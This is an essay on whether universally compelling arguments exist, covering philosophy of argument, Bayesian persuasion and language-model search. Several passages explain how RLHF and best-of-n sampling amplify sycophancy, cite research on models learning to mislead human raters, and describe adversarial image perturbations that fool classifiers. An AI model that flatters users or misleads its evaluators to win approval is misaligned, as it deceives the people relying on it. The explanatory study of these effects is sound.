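# Are There Universally Compelling Arguments, and Can Language Models Find Them by Search?

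## What would a universally compelling argument be?

A universally compelling argument is a text that every reader of a given kind must accept. The phrase can also mean a text that gets one particular reader to accept whatever conclusion the writer attaches to it. Philosophers have argued about such texts mainly to learn what argument can achieve. People who build AI systems have a more practical interest, because a program that writes fluently can produce thousands of texts, test them on someone and keep the ones that persuade.

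In October 2023, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it overtook people in general intelligence. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) compares this forecast with what has happened since. He reports that in experiments the best models now change people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, but he finds almost no effect in elections and on social media. Persuading everyone is much harder than outdoing the best human persuader, and how much harder depends on what "compelling" and "universal" mean.

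We use "reader" for any person or model that takes in a text and may change as a result, and "persuader" for whoever produces a text to change a reader's belief or action.

### Two senses of "compelling"

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), the philosopher Robert Nozick complained that philosophers treat argument as a way to force a belief on someone who may not want it. The penalty for resisting is weak. Anyone willing to be called "irrational" can keep his old opinion, and even a person with no answer left might just sit there smiling. Nozick jokingly suggested that philosophers might need an argument so strong that it makes the reader's brain reverberate, and "if the person refuses to accept the conclusion, he dies." Schmidtz (2002) reprints the passage in *Robert Nozick*.

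The joke uses two senses of "compelling." An argument is compelling in the psychological sense if it causes the reader to accept the conclusion. It is compelling in the rational sense if a reader who rejects the conclusion is making a mistake in reasoning. A forged statistic may persuade a hurried reader, but a reader who dismisses it has made no mistake. A correct four-hundred-page proof is compelling in the rational sense, since anyone who grants the premises and denies the theorem is wrong, but it changes few minds because few people finish reading it.

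The rhetorical theorists Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca made a related distinction in 1958. They called an argument "persuasive" if it claims validity only for a particular audience, and "convincing" if it "presumes to gain the adherence of every rational being". This usage is their own stipulation, according to *Persuade, Convince*; translators of classical rhetoric use the two verbs interchangeably.

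The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen used a similar idea to define success for arguments. On his criterion, as McGrath and Kelly explain in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* (2017), an argument succeeds just in case it could convert any ideally rational agnostic to its conclusion. The two senses coincide for such agnostics, since someone who makes no mistakes accepts whatever it would be a mistake to reject. Van Inwagen holds that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets this criterion, and his evidence is the way philosophers disagree. David Lewis, another metaphysician, agreed at least that nobody can knock opponents down "by sheer force of argument" (quoted in Ballantyne 2014). But real philosophers are busy, proud and attached to what they have published, so their disagreement directly shows only that arguments fail to compel in the psychological sense.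 Concluding that arguments also fail in the rational sense requires assuming that philosophers resemble ideal reasoners closely enough.

Accepting a conclusion also differs from acting on it. A reader's degree of belief in a claim, or credence, runs from 0 to 1, and one can treat acceptance as a credence above some threshold, say 0.9. A hiker might have a credence of 0.95 that a mushroom is safe and still not eat it, because a one-in-twenty chance of poisoning outweighs a free meal. People can also act without accepting a conclusion. A shopkeeper might open the till under threat without changing his mind about who owns the money. And a text has no effect on someone who never reads it. Tadepalli notes that, according to one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of the voters its chatbots targeted responded. With a language model, an observer usually sees only the action, which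 is what the model writes or does after reading the text.

### Universal over readers, universal over conclusions

A text is universal over readers if it works on every reader in a stated class. A text or method is universal over conclusions if it gets a given reader to accept any conclusion the persuader attaches to it. A text that does this is a master key for that reader.

Neither property implies the other. A short proof that there are infinitely many primes might convince everyone who can follow it, but it would establish only that one fact. Conversely, a man might believe any claim that carries his guru's signature. The signature could then convince him of anything, but it wouldn't persuade his neighbours. An argument can also support any conclusion in the rational sense, at least in principle. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a reader who accepts both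 a claim and its denial is committed to every conclusion.

Universality over readers is also easy to misread, because its meaning depends on the order of "every" and "some". Suppose three residents each read three leaflets in favour of a new tram line.

| | Cost figures | A commuter's story | The mayor's endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Omar | rejects | accepts | accepts |
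| Ruth | accepts | rejects | accepts |

Every row contains an "accepts", so for every reader some text works. No column is all "accepts", so no single text works on every reader. If $A(t,r)$ means "text $t$ gets reader $r$ to accept", then $\forall r\,\exists t\,A(t,r)$ is true and $\exists t\,\forall r\,A(t,r)$ is false. The second statement implies the first, but the first does not imply the second, even here, where each leaflet persuades two of the three residents.

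Sending all three leaflets in one envelope works only if no leaflet undermines another, and the mayor's endorsement may well put Ines off after the figures had persuaded her. It is better to talk to the residents first. A persuader who can ask each resident questions before picking a leaflet wins over all three with a single method, without needing a universal text.

Altman's later worry involves only the weaker claim, that for every reader there is some text that would persuade them. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he repeated a warning someone once gave him about people who think propaganda does not work on them: "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." He feared that one model, in conversation with the whole world, might subtly convince people of things without anybody intending it. Such a model would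 only need a way to find the right text for each person, not a single text that works on everyone. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. If some people cannot be persuaded of some conclusions by any text, then even the weaker claim is false.

### Four claims

How plausible a universal text is depends on the class of readers. Four versions of the claim, in falling order of strength, are worth testing:

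1. Some text binds every possible mind.
2. Some text binds every rational mind.
3. Some text binds nearly every human.
4. Some text binds nearly every language model.

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) denies the claim about possible minds, arguing that for any system that assents to a text, one could specify another that does not. This is also the only one of the four claims that implies the others. A text that binds every rational mind in the rational sense might still fail with people, who can follow a proof and refuse to accept its conclusion, and a text that works on nearly every person might have no effect on a model.

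Readers vary less with each step down the list. Possible minds need have nothing in common. Rational minds share at least some rules of inference, and humans also share a basic brain structure and grow up among other humans. Language models are trained with similar methods on overlapping collections of text. Unlike with a human, a persuader can also test a text on a model, start again with an identical copy that has no memory of the attempt, and repeat this as often as she can pay for.

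The claims also require different evidence. A single counterexample refutes a claim about every possible mind or every rational mind, and a thought experiment can supply one. A claim about "nearly every" reader is about a proportion, so testing it requires measurement. Each of the four claims also has a stronger version, in which the same text must work on all the readers it covers.

### Language models, training and search

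A language model is a neural network, which is software built from layers of simple connected units, with a number called a weight on each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers make one. In pre-training, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and a training program adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any text, but developers have not yet trained it to give the answers people want.

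Post-training steers the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices and score any response. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the score is a modelling device and should not be confused with human values. Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and apply the scores when it is used. In this method, called best-of-$n$, they draw $n$ candidate responses and send out the one with the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) discusses this alternative alongside training.

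Best-of-$n$ is plainly a search: it produces many candidate texts and keeps the one that scores best. Training against a reward model amounts to the same thing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat both as ways of reweighting what the original model would have written. In the idealised case, training turns the original probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ into

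$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when, among the original model's responses, it goes together with a high value of $e^{\beta r}$.

Suppose a model flatters a mistaken user in 20% of its answers and corrects him in the other 80%, and the reward model scores flattery 1 and correction 0. Training with $\beta=2$ raises the share of flattering answers to 65%. Best-of-4 sampling raises it to 59%, and best-of-16 to 97%. If the original model never flattered anyone, the share would stay at zero under both training and best-of-n sampling.

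Like flattery, a confident tone or an invented citation would spread if raters tended to approve of it. The score predicts a reader's approval, so training a model to raise it is a search for whatever convinces that reader, even if no developer wants a persuasive model. The search finds true and clear answers when approval closely follows the truth, but otherwise training can raise evaluators' approval while barely raising correctness, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

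On average, human raters favour agreement only modestly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three collections of human comparisons. In one of them, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable of the pair 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, an open site where users vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the lean appeared where the user was right and agreement was the proper answer. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3. What the search finds therefore depends a good deal on whose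 approval supplies the score. Even a small lean in the data can become large, because the formula multiplies it as $\beta$ grows.

In all of these cases the search changes the writer, but it can also change the input directly, which is how computer scientists came to the question. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image classifier label it wrongly. The search succeeded for every network and every image tried. In one set of photographs that the network had labelled correctly, it labelled every altered version "ostrich", although the average change was under 1% of the brightness range and people could hardly see it.

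Random changes would not have produced these pictures. On handwritten digits, the optimised changes reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network's accuracy was still 51%. An altered photograph makes the network answer "ostrich" without giving it a reason to, so the photograph is compelling only in the psychological sense.

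For every network and every image, some nearby picture fooled the network. The evidence was mixed on the stronger claim that one picture can fool many networks. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits optimised against one network on others, the error rates ran from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. Researchers call it transfer when a picture made to fool one network also fools another. Transfer happened even between networks trained on separate sets of images, and Szegedy and colleagues described the altered pictures as "somewhat universal".

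## Is there an argument that every possible mind must accept?

Nothing in a computer stands apart from the program and judges it. If a machine reviews its own code, it does so because someone wrote a routine for that, and it applies the standards in that routine. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments* partly to answer people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out the correct morality by itself, whatever its designers put in. He thinks their hope depends on picturing a reasonable core inside the machine, a ghost that reads the program and overrules any part that conflicts with a good argument.

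### A mind built to disagree

Without the ghost, Yudkowsky's case is short:

1. A mind is a physical system, and everything it does has physical causes.
2. Accepting an argument is therefore a physical event in that system.
3. For any physical system that does one thing after meeting an argument, someone could specify another system that does something else.
4. So for any argument that one mind accepts, there is a possible mind that meets the same argument and does not accept it.

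To illustrate the third premise, Yudkowsky imagines a transistor that outputs +3 volts when a mind accepts an argument. He then imagines the same mind built with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little gray man inside, who climbs out at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. This breaks no law of physics, since the builder put the gray man there. An argument that convinced every mind would need some further force to stop him, and nobody built one in. Yudkowsky calls compulsion "a property of minds" rather than of arguments.

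A small change to the example gives a stronger result. If the gray man blocks assent to everything, no text can persuade that mind, so it isn't even true that every possible mind has some text that would persuade it. If he instead forces the voltage to +3 whatever comes in, the result is a mind that any text persuades.

One could object that the altered machine doesn't really disagree. If the transistor only drives a loudspeaker, the machine may still believe the conclusion while saying "no". A driver who believes that a bridge is out takes another road, warns her friends and is surprised to see a lorry come across. To remove that belief, the gray man would have to change all of these responses. That is harder, but it still looks possible for a single belief about a bridge.

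It is less clear that Yudkowsky could remove a basic rule of logic from a mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot credit a creature with beliefs unless most of them fit together and are true in our view. A system that never concludes $q$ from "$p$" and "if $p$ then $q$" might fail this condition, and then it would not count as a mind that rejects logic, or as a mind at all. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a companion essay from the day before, Yudkowsky complains about people who declare that anything that reasons differently is not a mind "by definition". Davidson at least has an independent reason for drawing the line. But his condition concerns beliefs as a whole, so a mind that reasons well about everything except one argument would meet it. Yudkowsky needs only one such mind for each argument.

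All of this is only about what is psychologically compelling. A mind may still be making a mistake when the gray man stops it from accepting a proof.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky also offers a quicker argument about minds that can be fully described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly $2^{10^{12}}$ of them. He says a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, so it would be surprising if one text convinced them all.

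If counting were enough, though, every universal claim about minds would look false, including the obviously true ones. Every mind that someone can describe in a trillion bits can also be described in two trillion, and the huge number of minds gives no reason to doubt it. The number of cases matters only if each case has some chance of being an exception. Suppose each of $N$ minds independently has probability $p$ of rejecting a text. The chance that none of them rejects it is

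$$(1-p)^N.$$

With $N=2^{10^{12}}$, this chance is practically zero even if $p$ is only one in $10^{100}$. But if $p$ is exactly zero, the chance is 1, however large $N$ is. Someone who believes that an argument is universally compelling thinks that $p$ is zero for that argument, because no mind could reject it, so the number of minds does not answer her. That number is a good reason to doubt that a text picked at random is universally compelling, but the case against a text that someone has picked for a reason depends on the gray man.

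### The Tortoise and Achilles

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), came to a similar difficulty from logic. The Tortoise shows Achilles a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks about a reader who accepts A and B but not the connecting statement, "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise then says he is that reader and asks Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z.

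Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant the connecting statement, which they call C. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it in his notebook. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles says that Z follows from the three of them. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if", which he has not granted yet. So they write it down as D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and still refuses Z. Achilles protests that logic would force the Tortoise to accept Z, and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as well, as E.

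Each new premise has the same form. If $C_1$ is the statement $(A\land B)\to Z$, then the later ones are

$$C_{n+1}=(A\land B\land C_1\land\dots\land C_n)\to Z.$$

However many of these the Tortoise accepts, there is always another he has not. When the narrator passes again some months later, the notebook is nearly full. They have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

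Achilles goes wrong when he first agrees to write the rule down as a premise, because believing a premise is different from applying a rule to one's beliefs. In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky says that the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", a process that adds $Y$ to his beliefs once he believes both $X$ and "if $X$ then $Y$". A rock lacks this process too, so no argument can convince it. A program that checks mathematical proofs accepts valid ones only because its programmers built in the rules of inference, which a proof could not have supplied.

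Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, although a logical puzzle he had published a year earlier drew responses at once. Philosophers now consider the dialogue a classic. Saul Kripke drew a further lesson from it, that there are basic logical principles nobody can adopt. Devitt and Roberts (2023) discuss this as the adoption problem in *Changing Our Logic*. For example, a man who has never inferred an instance from a universal statement might accept that all ravens are black and that this bird is a raven, but not conclude that the bird is black. Telling him that every universal statement implies each of its instances would not help, even if he believed it, because that principle is itself universal, and he would already need to be able to make this kind of inference to apply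 it to ravens.

Romina Padró, in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, separates two stages. The man accepts the principle, and then, because he has accepted it, he begins to infer by it. A text can get him to accept the principle, but it is hard to see how it could get him to infer by it. *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) treats the problem as less severe. It traces the problem to natural assumptions that one can resist, then defends a modified version of it for a large class of basic principles. In any case, the problem concerns learning a rule by accepting a statement of it, so the man might still learn the rule through practice or surgery.

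Carroll's Tortoise is still wrong not to accept Z. If A and B are true, Z is true whether or not he accepts it. The argument is therefore compelling in the rational sense but not, for him, in the psychological sense.

### Mathematics and science are no safer

Yudkowsky's argument applies to mathematics and science as much as to ethics, though readers who meet it in discussions of ethics often take it to show that morality is arbitrary. The gray man can block a proof about prime numbers as easily as a case against cruelty, and the Tortoise's triangle comes from geometry. A mind could also reject the induction that science relies on and expect every pattern to break, so that after ten thousand sunrises it thinks the sun is due to stop rising. Pointing out that its forecasts always fail would not change its mind, because by its own rule a long record of failure is a reason to expect success.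 Even two minds that both update correctly can make opposite forecasts from the same evidence if they started with different assumptions.

So anyone who thinks ethics is arbitrary because some possible mind would reject every moral argument should say the same about arithmetic and the age of the Earth. Few people want to, and most would just say that the sun-doubting mind is wrong about the sun.

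When people call a proof universally compelling, they mean that it would convince anyone reasonably sane, not that it would convince a rock, a pocket calculator or a sabotaged machine. This claim needs a test of sanity that doesn't depend on agreement with us. Otherwise "sane" could end up meaning "accepts our arguments", which would make the claim true by definition.

The need to survive in a complicated world may give minds some shared habits of reasoning. A mind functions if wanting something makes it more likely to get that thing. A creature that wants to live, but drinks something because it believes the drink will kill it, will not survive long. Neither will one that expects food to be wherever it has never found food before. To function, a mind must mostly draw the conclusions its beliefs support and mostly expect the future to resemble the past. Arguments that rely only on those habits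 should therefore work on nearly all functioning minds.

This restores a good deal of universality, but only for general habits of reasoning. A creature can reject a particular argument and still prosper. It can live without believing that there are infinitely many primes, because bad reasoning about prime numbers is much less reliably harmful than bad reasoning about lions. People also often do well by refusing to see a truth that would lose them their jobs or friends.

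Mistakes about means also lead to failure more reliably than bad ends do. A bridge built on wrong arithmetic falls down whatever the builder wanted it for, but a swindler with no interest in honesty may stay rich all his life. Someone could answer that creatures need morality to function too, because those that live together, can hurt each other and have to share scarce goods all need some rules for getting along. That seems right for creatures of roughly equal strength, but a mind much stronger than its neighbours could function very well and get what it wants without keeping any bargain with them. Ethics does look different from arithmetic here, though the difference comes from what success requires and not from the gray man.

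### Does reason itself give everyone the same reasons?

Kant thought that morality binds all rational agents, including the swindler, simply because they are rational. On this view, a moral argument is compelling in the rational sense for anyone who can act for a reason, even if many people ignore it. Yudkowsky's argument does not bear on this claim, but the claim still needs an argument showing that the swindler is making a mistake.

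Christine Korsgaard gave an influential modern version of the Kantian case in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A human being can notice that she wants something and ask whether to act on that desire. To answer, she needs a reason, and she finds one in what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, an idea of who she is, such as a mother, a doctor or a citizen. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave them all up she would have no reason to do anything. She needs them because she is a reflective creature who can't act without reasons, and Korsgaard calls this her humanity. So whenever she treats any reason as a good one, she is valuing her own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are, so if your humanity gives you reasons, it gives me reasons too. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts at all is committed to valuing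 other people.

Bernard Williams gave grounds for doubting that any argument could persuade everyone. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to want to do it. He counted loyalties, projects and habits of judgment as motives, along with desires, and he held that deliberation could correct her mistakes. On this view, a man who wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol.

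Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because the men of the family have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams could not see what it would mean to say that Owen has this reason if nothing in him would respond to it, however clearly he thought about it. His family can call him a disappointment, but they can't say he has reasoned badly. Much like Achilles, they are adding premises for someone who has nothing to connect them to.

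In "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), Korsgaard accepted Williams's condition that a reason must be able to move a person insofar as she is rational, but pointed out that this leaves open what being rational involves. If thinking clearly about action leads everyone to morality, then everyone can reach moral reasons from where they start, including Owen and the swindler. Williams later agreed that a Kantian could meet his condition in this way, but he didn't believe that Kant's argument worked. They therefore disagree about whether Korsgaard's derivation of morality from rationality succeeds.

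To test whether there is an argument that every possible mind must accept, Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, knows all the relevant facts and holds no two attitudes that conflict. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Sharon Street accepts the unwelcome conclusion that this Caligula, if he really is coherent, has most reason to torture people. She adds that he would be far stranger than the Roman emperor. Real cruel people usually also want affection, respect or a good opinion of themselves, and an argument can appeal to those desires. A Caligula with none of them would be more like an alien than a bad man, and our horror at him is partly a response to the human being we can't help imagining in his place.

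Street also objects to the step in Korsgaard's argument where the agent stands back from all her identities at once and asks why she should value anything. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012), Street replies that once the agent sets every value aside, there are no standards left by which any answer could be right or wrong. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point about the "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness", the imagined listener who assumes nothing and follows reason alone. He says that taking away all of a mind's assumptions leaves a rock.

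The step from my humanity to yours seems weaker still. Caligula can value his own power to act for reasons and understand that his victims value theirs. Because their reasons are public, he can grasp them, but it doesn't follow that he must act on them. David Enoch raises another objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), where he asks why anyone should care about being an agent. Someone could decide to be a "shmagent", who does things much as agents do but without the commitments that supposedly come with agency. Defenders of the Kantian view reply that nobody can opt out of acting. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to play it well.

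On balance, the attempt to derive morality from agency has not succeeded. I would not say the same of attempts to derive the requirements to be consistent and to take the means to one's own ends, since even Caligula needs to meet both. An argument that relies only on these requirements may well bind every rational agent in the rational sense, and most mathematical arguments are probably of this kind.

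### What this means for moral realism

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Nothing said so far refutes this view. The sun will rise whether or not every mind expects it to, and torture could likewise be wrong even if some minds can't see that it is or don't care. Realists can therefore accept that no argument would persuade Caligula without giving up much of their view.

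Some realists will say that Caligula's cruelty is wrong but that he has no reason to stop. That is consistent, but it implies that a clear-headed agent could understand morality thoroughly and ignore it. Others, such as Derek Parfit, insist that he does have a reason to stop and fails to see it. On this view a person can be fully coherent, know every ordinary fact and still be wrong about what to do. Street denies that there is any further fact to be wrong about. No text addressed to Caligula could settle the matter, because it would need a premise that he doesn't hold and that coherence doesn't require him to hold. Realists will add that his refusal to accept the premise is no evidence against it.

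Yudkowsky's warning about machines does not depend on who is right here. Even if there is a true morality and a machine could discover it, the machine would act on it only if something in its design connected believing that an act is right with doing it. He illustrates this with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind can believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle and that there is a toddler on the tracks, yet do nothing because it has no process that sends fuzzle actions to its motors. Adding the belief that one ought to do what is fuzzle doesn't help, for the same reason that adding C didn't help Achilles.

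### Choosing the audience

Philosophers who want a usable standard of success usually specify an audience instead of considering all possible minds. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca define a convincing argument as one addressed to every rational being. They recognize that no one can consult all such beings, and say that each speaker constructs a "universal audience" from what he knows of other people, and that different cultures and periods construct different ones. The speaker claims that everyone ought to agree, not that everyone will. He may dismiss someone who still refuses as unreasonable, but he will look ridiculous if he dismisses too many people, or people who are obviously intelligent. This describes quite well how people argue, but it is a weak test of an argument because the speaker also decides whose disagreement counts.

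Van Inwagen tries not to leave that decision to the speaker. The ideal agnostics in his criterion listen to a formal debate in which an equally able opponent argues the other side. According to Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, everyone present is intellectually honest and has the highest possible intelligence, endless patience and unlimited time. They meet in a quiet room with a blackboard. The listeners have no opinion on the question and don't care which side wins, but they want to know the answer.

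Van Inwagen's imagined listeners come from our own time and culture and share its common beliefs. He accepts that an argument's success can therefore depend on when it is given, and that a successful argument can have a false conclusion. An argument that space is infinite might have won over an eighteenth-century audience but would fail today, because an opponent could now point out that many scientists think space may be finite. The advantage of using imagined listeners is that an argument doesn't fail just because someone can't follow it. Hu observes that if success depended on actual listeners, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would succeed with a group of mathematicians and fail with a group of politicians.

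Nobody can stage the ideal debate, so van Inwagen relies on the disagreement among real philosophers, who have examined the famous arguments for a very long time under conditions he thinks are close enough to ideal. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, doubts that this disagreement settles the matter, because philosophical arguments are hard to state clearly and easy to misunderstand. Philosophers might keep disagreeing even if some of them had conclusive arguments. He also notes that nobody could conclusively prove that philosophy contains no conclusive arguments, because that proof would itself be a conclusive philosophical argument.

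In *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, McGrath and Kelly raise a different objection, that a neutral ideal listener cannot exist in the cases that matter most. Hu reconstructs their reasoning as follows. Suppose an obviously valid argument reaches an important philosophical conclusion using only premises that everyone knows. If any argument is successful, this one is. But ideal listeners know the premises too, and they are good enough at logic to believe whatever follows from what they know, so they already believed the conclusion before the debate began. The argument therefore fails van Inwagen's test, because there are no neutral listeners to convert.

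Hu defends van Inwagen by making the listeners a little less ideal. A person can know two things and never think of them together. For example, most people know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that mourners put flowers on graves, but haven't noticed that mourners put reproductive organs on graves. Hu distinguishes the logical skill needed to see what follows from a set of premises from the "psychological acumen" needed to bring the premises together. Ideal listeners could have perfect logical skill but only ordinary psychological acumen, and an argument would then help them by putting the premises side by side. McGrath and Kelly could answer that listeners with unlimited time would work through every combination of things they know. Hu replies that the listeners get unlimited time only once the debate starts.

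That keeps the test consistent, but the choice of audience creates problems. Perfect reasoners who knew the axioms would already believe every theorem, so no proof could convert them. With weaker reasoners, a failure to convince may be the listeners' fault. Hu's listeners are somewhere in between, and whether a given argument succeeds may depend on exactly how well they reason.

Ballantyne defines a knockdown argument by how readers ought to respond to it, rather than how they do. On his final definition, an argument is knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that she did, would be *strongly* irrational not to accept its conclusion. He reaches this by revising simpler definitions. The first is that all experts accept the argument. Van Inwagen once thought there was a conclusive case for Church's thesis, a claim about which problems a mechanical procedure can solve,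 but changed his mind on learning that the mathematician László Kalmár doubted it. But experts can share a bias, and some may never have heard of the argument. Ballantyne next tries saying that anyone who understands the argument would be irrational not to accept it. He then imagines Claire, who understands it but has good reason to think, wrongly, that she has just eaten peyote, and so sensibly wonders whether she has understood anything. To handle her case, he excludes readers who have grounds to doubt their own understanding. He adds "strongly" because it is slightly irrational to reject even a feeble argument for no reason, so feeble arguments would otherwise count as knockdown.

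This is "compelling" in the rational sense with the obvious exceptions dealt with, and an argument can meet this standard even if nobody accepts it. Like van Inwagen's test, the standard does not guarantee that the conclusion is true. Ballantyne suggests that physicists before Einstein had knockdown arguments that light travels through an ether, which does not exist.

Ballantyne then uses the definition against van Inwagen, who thinks that geology has knockdown arguments but philosophy has none for any substantive conclusion. If geologists have established that the continents move, they have also established that motion exists, which followers of Zeno denied. If historians have established that the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, they have also established that the world did not begin five minutes ago. *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015) replies that an argument can be knockdown in geology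 and beg the question in philosophy. This seems right about the sceptic, since someone who seriously wonders whether the world is five minutes old will also doubt Peterson's birth certificate. Ballantyne can still say that the conclusion meets historians' standard of evidence, and that a philosopher who asks for more should explain why. Which premises an argument may use depends on what its readers already grant, even when the question is what they ought to conclude.

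Van Inwagen's test also does not measure partial success. David Alexander objects that it leaves anyone who is undecided on a philosophical question undecided forever, since no argument is ever good enough to move her. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* keeps the neutral listener but no longer requires that she adopt the view, so some arguments can succeed, at least to a degree. That seems the better measure. If acceptance means a credence above 0.9, an argument that moves a neutral listener from 0.5 to 0.8 fails van Inwagen's test, just as one that leaves her at 0.5 does.

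## Can a reasoner who updates correctly be talked into anything?

Moving a neutral listener from 0.5 to 0.8 may be exactly right, or it may be too much. Probability theory has a rule for how far she should move. To use it, she needs her present credence $p$ in a claim $H$, and estimates of how likely the evidence $E$ would be if $H$ were true and if $H$ were false. By Bayes' theorem, her new credence should be

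$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{p\,P(E\mid H)}{p\,P(E\mid H)+(1-p)\,P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car has a bad gearbox. A mechanic's test flags 90% of bad gearboxes and 10% of good ones. If the test flags the car, her credence rises to 69%, and if it doesn't, her credence falls to 3%. Before the test, she thinks a flag has a 26% chance and no flag has a 74% chance. Weighted by those chances, her credence after the test averages 20%, the same as before it.

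This is true of any evidence, because

$$\sum_E P(E)\,P(H\mid E)=\sum_E P(H\text{ and }E)=P(H).$$

A reader who updates correctly therefore never expects to change her mind in a particular direction. If she knew that tomorrow's sales talk would leave her keener on the car, she would be keener already. Her expectation averages over everything she thinks might happen, so someone who knows more can expect her to move. A mechanic who knows that the gearbox is bad expects the test to bring her credence that it is bad to about 63%, while one who knows it is good expects about 9%. But no test can raise her credence on average both when the gearbox is bad and when it is good.

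Correct updating doesn't make readers with different assumptions agree. *Change my view*, a 2026 philosophy paper, explains how two fully rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, for instance if one trusts the newspaper that reported it and the other thinks the newspaper usually lies. A text that persuaded every ideal reader would have to persuade them whatever else they believed.

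### Changing decisions without changing average belief

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

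With no investigation, she acquits everyone. With a perfect one, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, the results are:

| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 300 guilty | 300 | 0 |
| 700 innocent | 300 | 400 |

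Half of the defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge's credence after that result is 0.5 and she convicts. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent, but a slightly more accurate test would make this assumption unnecessary.) She convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. Her average credence is still $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes only at a threshold. She would have acquitted the 400 anyway, so he loses nothing when her credence in their guilt drops from 0.3 to zero. That drop lets him raise her credence in the guilt of the other 600 just far enough for her to convict. If the sentence rose in proportion to her credence, he would gain nothing. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 700 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted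 everyone.

No investigation could raise her credence to 0.5 in more than $0.3/0.5$, or 60%, of cases, because her credence averages 0.3 and can't fall below zero. More generally, a persuader can raise a reader's credence from $p$ to $c$ at most $p/c$ of the time. If the reader thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true and the threshold is 0.95, that limit is barely more than 1%.

### How often a false claim can win

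That limit includes cases where the claim is true. A reader worried about deception will want to know how often she would come to believe something false.

Consider every piece of evidence $E$ that would bring her credence in $H$ to $c$ or higher. After seeing it, she must think $H$ at least $c/(1-c)$ times as likely as its denial, so

$$P(E\text{ and }\neg H)\le\frac{1-c}{c}\,P(E\text{ and }H).$$

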